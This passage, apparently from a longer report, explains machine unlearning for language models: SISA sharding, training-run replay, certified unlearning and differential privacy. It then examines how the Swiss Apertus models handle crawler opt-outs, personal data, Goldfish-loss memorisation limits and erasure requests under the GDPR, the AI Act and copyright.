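1. The developer splits the training data into shards, with each document in exactly one shard.
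2. A separate model learns from each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves the weights before adding a new slice.
4. When a user asks something, the software puts the question to all the models and combines their answers.

To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the weights saved before training on the slice that included it. The result is exact because the other models were never trained on the document.

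With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, but the saving shrinks as requests add up. A given shard escapes one random request with a probability of 0.95, and 20 of them with a probability of about 0.36. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$20\times(1-0.95^{20})\approx 12.8.$$

Twenty requests thus require almost two-thirds as much computation as a full retraining, and 100 would affect practically every shard. Removing a song whose lyrics appear on 50 websites would alone affect 18 or 19 shards.

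SISA suits large language models poorly. Each of the 20 models learns from only 5% of the data, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of "weak learners". If all 20 are as large as the original model, every answer takes 20 times as much computation. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA needs other methods to limit the loss of accuracy on complex tasks. One is transfer learning, in which each model starts from the same pretrained model. For a language model, that would largely defeat the purpose, because all 20 models would inherit whatever the pretrained model had memorised.

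Combining the models' answers is less of an obstacle. The original method combines them by voting, which works for classification but not for most of the database tasks in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023). A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so the software could average the 20 models' probabilities for each token.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also requires that requests don't depend on the published model. But people tend to complain because of what a model has produced, as GEMA did about its lyrics. Their requests then depend on how the training happened to turn out, and the parts of the model that the developer doesn't retrain are no longer a fair sample of what retraining could have produced. The paper proposes a variant that chooses shards independently of one another and has guarantees for such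 requests too.

### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single ordinary model and makes its training repeatable. During training, the software logs the documents in each small batch and their order, the random-number seed, the learning rate and the weight update the batch belongs to. It also saves occasional checkpoints of the weights and the optimiser state (running averages that help set the size of the next update). To delete some documents, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the training, replacing them with dummy text that has no effect on the weights.

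The result matches, bit for bit, the weights and optimiser state of a reference run in which the deleted documents had no effect on training. Ordinary retraining is slightly different because it would close the gaps left by the deleted documents, putting the remaining documents into different batches. In tests on a model with 160 million weights, this led to different weights. The deleted documents have no influence in either case, but a company that claims exact deletion should say which of the two it means.

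Replay reproduced the reference run in every test. In one test, it deleted 5% of the records from further training of Pythia 2.8B and matched all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model. But each test ran on a single chip. Large models train on thousands of chips, which may add up numbers in a different order and so round them differently, and Abdullah X hasn't shown that replay is exact in that case. The tests also covered only additional training of finished models. Replay couldn't delete anything Pythia had learned in its original training, because nobody had kept the log that replay needs.

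The log takes up little space. For Pythia 2.8B it was 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint was 11.1 gigabytes. Across the three models tested, the log was 0.02% to 0.2% of the size of a checkpoint. The checkpoints take up most of the storage, but Abdullah X doesn't give their total size.

Computing time is a bigger problem. If the deleted documents are scattered at random, the developer has to repeat the training from the earliest one onwards. With $m$ documents, the expected share to repeat is about $m/(m+1)$, which is half for one document and 95% for 20. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. SISA would need less retraining for 20 scattered requests, at 64%, but replay produces one normal model. Replay saves more if the deleted documents came late in training, so a developer could leave the riskiest material, such as customers' emails, until last.

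Abdullah X also deleted 400 of the 4,000 questions and answers in TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, from further training of a Llama model. The deletion was exact, yet the model failed TOFU's test of forgetting, with a *p*-value of about 0.00000004 (a pass is anything above 0.05). A regulator who relied on this test alone would have rejected the deletion. The result is not evidence that the deletion failed, because the comparison model came from a different training run and the Llama model may have learned little about the invented authors in the first place.

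### Certified unlearning and differential privacy

Certified unlearning limits how much the results of unlearning may differ from those of retraining, instead of requiring an exact match. Marino and colleagues apply this limit, the $(\epsilon,\delta)$ bound, to the AI Act. Apart from rare exceptions, which $\delta$ allows for, no result may be more than $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the other way round. The definition in *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) requires this for any training data and any part of it that the developer might delete. The bound limits what even an expert with full access to the weights could find out. If a coin toss decides whether the expert receives the unlearned model or the retrained one, then with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$ the expert will guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

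Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, has the same mathematical form. It compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all but a single record. A developer who has trained a model this way and receives an erasure request for one record already meets the bound without changing the model, because the record barely affected it. The protection weakens if a text appears many times, since $k$ copies multiply $\epsilon$ by $k$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 copies, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ rises from 1.1 to about 22,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

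Methods that adjust an existing model also rely on noise. The proof in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) first sets an upper limit $\Delta$ on how far the adjusted weights can be from the retrained ones. The method then adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about $4.8\,\Delta$. In a model with 70 billion weights, the noise would shift the weights by a total of about 1.3 million times $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ would have to be tiny for the model to keep working. The limit also grows with the square of the number of deleted records, and proving it requires a training objective with a single lowest point, which language models don't have.

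*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova et al., 2025) avoids that last requirement by capping the size of the weights or of each update and adding noise along the way. Its guarantee can apply to neural networks in general, but nobody appears to have certified a deletion from a large language model yet. Differentially private training has got further. Google's VaultGemma (2025) has a billion weights and a guarantee of $\epsilon=2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At that value the expert could be correct up to 88% of the time, and Google said such models were comparable in ability to ordinary ones from about five years earlier.

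### Checking a deletion from outside

A certificate of this kind describes a procedure, but a regulator usually has only one finished model to examine. Examining one model can't confirm a statement about probabilities, just as one throw can't show that a die is fair. The regulator would have to check that the mathematical proof is correct, that its assumptions hold for this model, and that the company ran the code with the stated amount of noise. A data protection authority could do this with good engineers and access to the company's systems, but not from the weights alone.

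Replay is easier to check. The regulator could take the checkpoint, the log and the reduced dataset, repeat the run on the same type of chip with the same software, and compare the results. This would take as much computing as the company's own replay. Abdullah X's reference run and replay share most of their code, so a bug could still affect both in the same way without being noticed. A company that controls both the files and their recorded fingerprints could also replace them together without detection. An outside body that received the fingerprints during training could prevent this.

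The log can itself be a privacy problem, because it keeps an identifier for each deleted document, and the identifier might contain a name. Copies of a deleted document may also remain in backups and later checkpoints. Abdullah X does not claim that replay alone satisfies the GDPR's right to erasure.

### When other documents repeat the fact

Exact deletion removes the influence of particular documents, but the right to erasure concerns information about a person. Suppose the training data contains three copies of a club newsletter with a woman's home address, and the company finds only one. It can remove that copy's influence exactly, but the resulting model can still memorise the address from the other two.

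Near-copies have the same effect. Some researchers have reported that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object that these researchers left near-duplicates of the passages in the training data, so the models had in effect seen the text. A company honouring a deletion request therefore has to search for reworded versions as well as copies. That is feasible for an unusual surname, but much harder for a sentence like "she lives above the bakery".

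### How Apertus treats opt-outs and personal data

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team published the weights, the training code, the checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild the training data, so outsiders can check much of what the team reports.

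Collections of web text usually exclude a website only if it had opted out by the time the crawler visited. In January 2025, the Apertus team fetched the robots.txt files, which websites use to tell crawlers what they may copy, from the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked any AI crawler on the team's list, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team removed its pages from all the crawls back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

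It is unclear whether the TDM exception requires this, because Article 4 doesn't specify what a later opt-out means for earlier copies. The practice is fairer to people who had never heard of AI crawlers in 2015. But whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt, and that may not be the author. If a songwriter's own site blocks crawlers and a lyrics site doesn't, the lyrics stay in the data. Pages also stayed in if the team couldn't retrieve the site's robots.txt.

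The filter for personal data is much narrower. It recognises email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers by their format and replaces them with placeholders. The team didn't apply it to mathematics and code, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. Names, home addresses and diagnoses have no such format, so the filter would miss the woman's address.

### Skipping one token in fifty

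The team also changed the training itself, using the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the sum that training lowers:

$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i\,\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skips about one token in 50. When the finished model reaches a skipped token in a memorised passage, it has to predict a token it wasn't trained to predict there, and a wrong prediction tends to make the following text differ from the original.

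The software chooses which tokens to skip using a hash, a number computed from the preceding 50 tokens, so it always skips the same tokens in an identical passage. If it chose afresh each time, the model would learn from one copy what it had skipped in another. Hans and colleagues introduced the method in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). They see this consistent skipping as an advantage over differential privacy, which fails when a document appears many times, but they also state that their method comes with no guarantees.

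The method is much better suited to protecting long texts such as novels than short personal details, because a short passage may contain no skipped tokens. A 500-token passage contains ten on average, but a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of containing none, and a ten-token home address has an 82% chance.

The Goldfish loss works well on long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models on passages from old books up to 128 times and scored how much of each passage they reproduced in the right order, where 1 means all of it. An ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 repetitions, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested a far stronger setting, which skips half of all tokens, in models with up to 405 billion weights. Memorisation fell to about the level measured on text left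 out of the experiment. It was slightly higher in the largest model, probably because that model had memorised the skipped tokens in its original training.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus itself by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data between 1 and 128 times. On the same scale, the 70B model scored 0.188 for passages it had seen 128 times and 0.178 for passages it had never seen. The model tended to repeat itself with these settings, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so they retested it with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The repetition largely disappeared, but the scores stayed about the same.

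Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All came from famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which were also on many web pages in the training data. A different line break changes the hash, so the model could learn tokens from one version that it had skipped in another. This is a serious weakness for copyright, because the works that models memorise most, like *Harry Potter*, tend to exist online in many slightly different copies.

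These tests covered only what the model writes. The model might still have learned the other 98% of a song's tokens. An expert could check by feeding it the real lyrics and measuring the probability it gives each token. If most of the probabilities were high, a court that followed the Munich ruling's broader wording might find that the song was in the weights.

The Goldfish loss seems to do little harm to quality. An 8B model trained with it did slightly better than an ordinary one on most tests, and a 1B model did slightly worse on several. Those models trained on only 83 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence about Apertus. On the general language tests listed in Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the model's download page, Apertus averaged 67.5%, Llama 3.1 70B 67.3% and Qwen 2.5 72B 69.8%. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and the Apertus project's leaders don't aim to compete with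 the best commercial models.

### Deletion requests after publication

On the 2025 download page, the Apertus team told users to look out for an output filter that would remove personal data people had asked the team to delete. According to the model's use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, users would download a file of hash values every six months and apply it to the model's answers. Hashing makes personal data such as addresses unreadable, but the filter would miss an address written differently because its hash would be different. Anyone could also hash all the addresses in a town and see which were in the file.

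The filter had still not appeared when the team published version 1.5 in July 2026. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, says the team will also try to deal with deletion requests by updating its data filters, and will publish new weights at least twice a year. Someone who asks for erasure could therefore wait up to six months, while the GDPR normally allows one month.

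New weights are not a thorough remedy here, because version 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0 rather than training from scratch. The larger model is trained on another 2 trillion tokens, but it starts from weights that may already hold the data. The team could in principle return to a checkpoint from before a page first appeared. For 20 pages scattered through the training data, they would have to repeat about 95% of the original run, which would take about 86 days on 4,096 chips.

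| Duty | What the Apertus team does | What it leaves to users |
|---|---|---|
| Respect opt-outs (AI Act and copyright) | Removes opted-out sites, even from old crawls | Opt-outs for any text they add |
| Keep copies of works out of the weights (copyright) | Skips tokens, which fails for some famous texts | Testing their own copy of the model |
| Prevent infringing answers (copyright) | Relies on the same token skipping | Output filters |
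| Erase personal data (GDPR) | Filters future training data | Updating the model, filtering answers, replying to requests |
| Keep statements about people accurate (GDPR) | Warns that the model makes mistakes | Correcting false answers |

The AI Act also requires a public summary of the training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by an Irish research group, gives the team's summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, largely because it mentions crawlers without explaining how the team used them. The Act's duties on systemic risk probably don't apply, since the training took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. The team removed the 5% of documents that its software rated most toxic in each of nine languages, but that filter detects abuse and prejudice, not dangerous biology. The team didn't try to make the model resist jailbreaks and left such safeguards to whoever runs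 it, because further training can undo them in an open-weight model.

The use policy describes users as independent controllers of any personal data they process. That is right for a company that runs Apertus in its own customer service, since the company decides why and how to use the model. But the Swiss team chose the training data, and a policy can't change who made that decision.

According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Basel news outlet Bajour runs the model locally in its newsroom, and the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents. If the woman's address is in the 2025 weights, the team can keep it out of future training data but can't remove it from copies like these.
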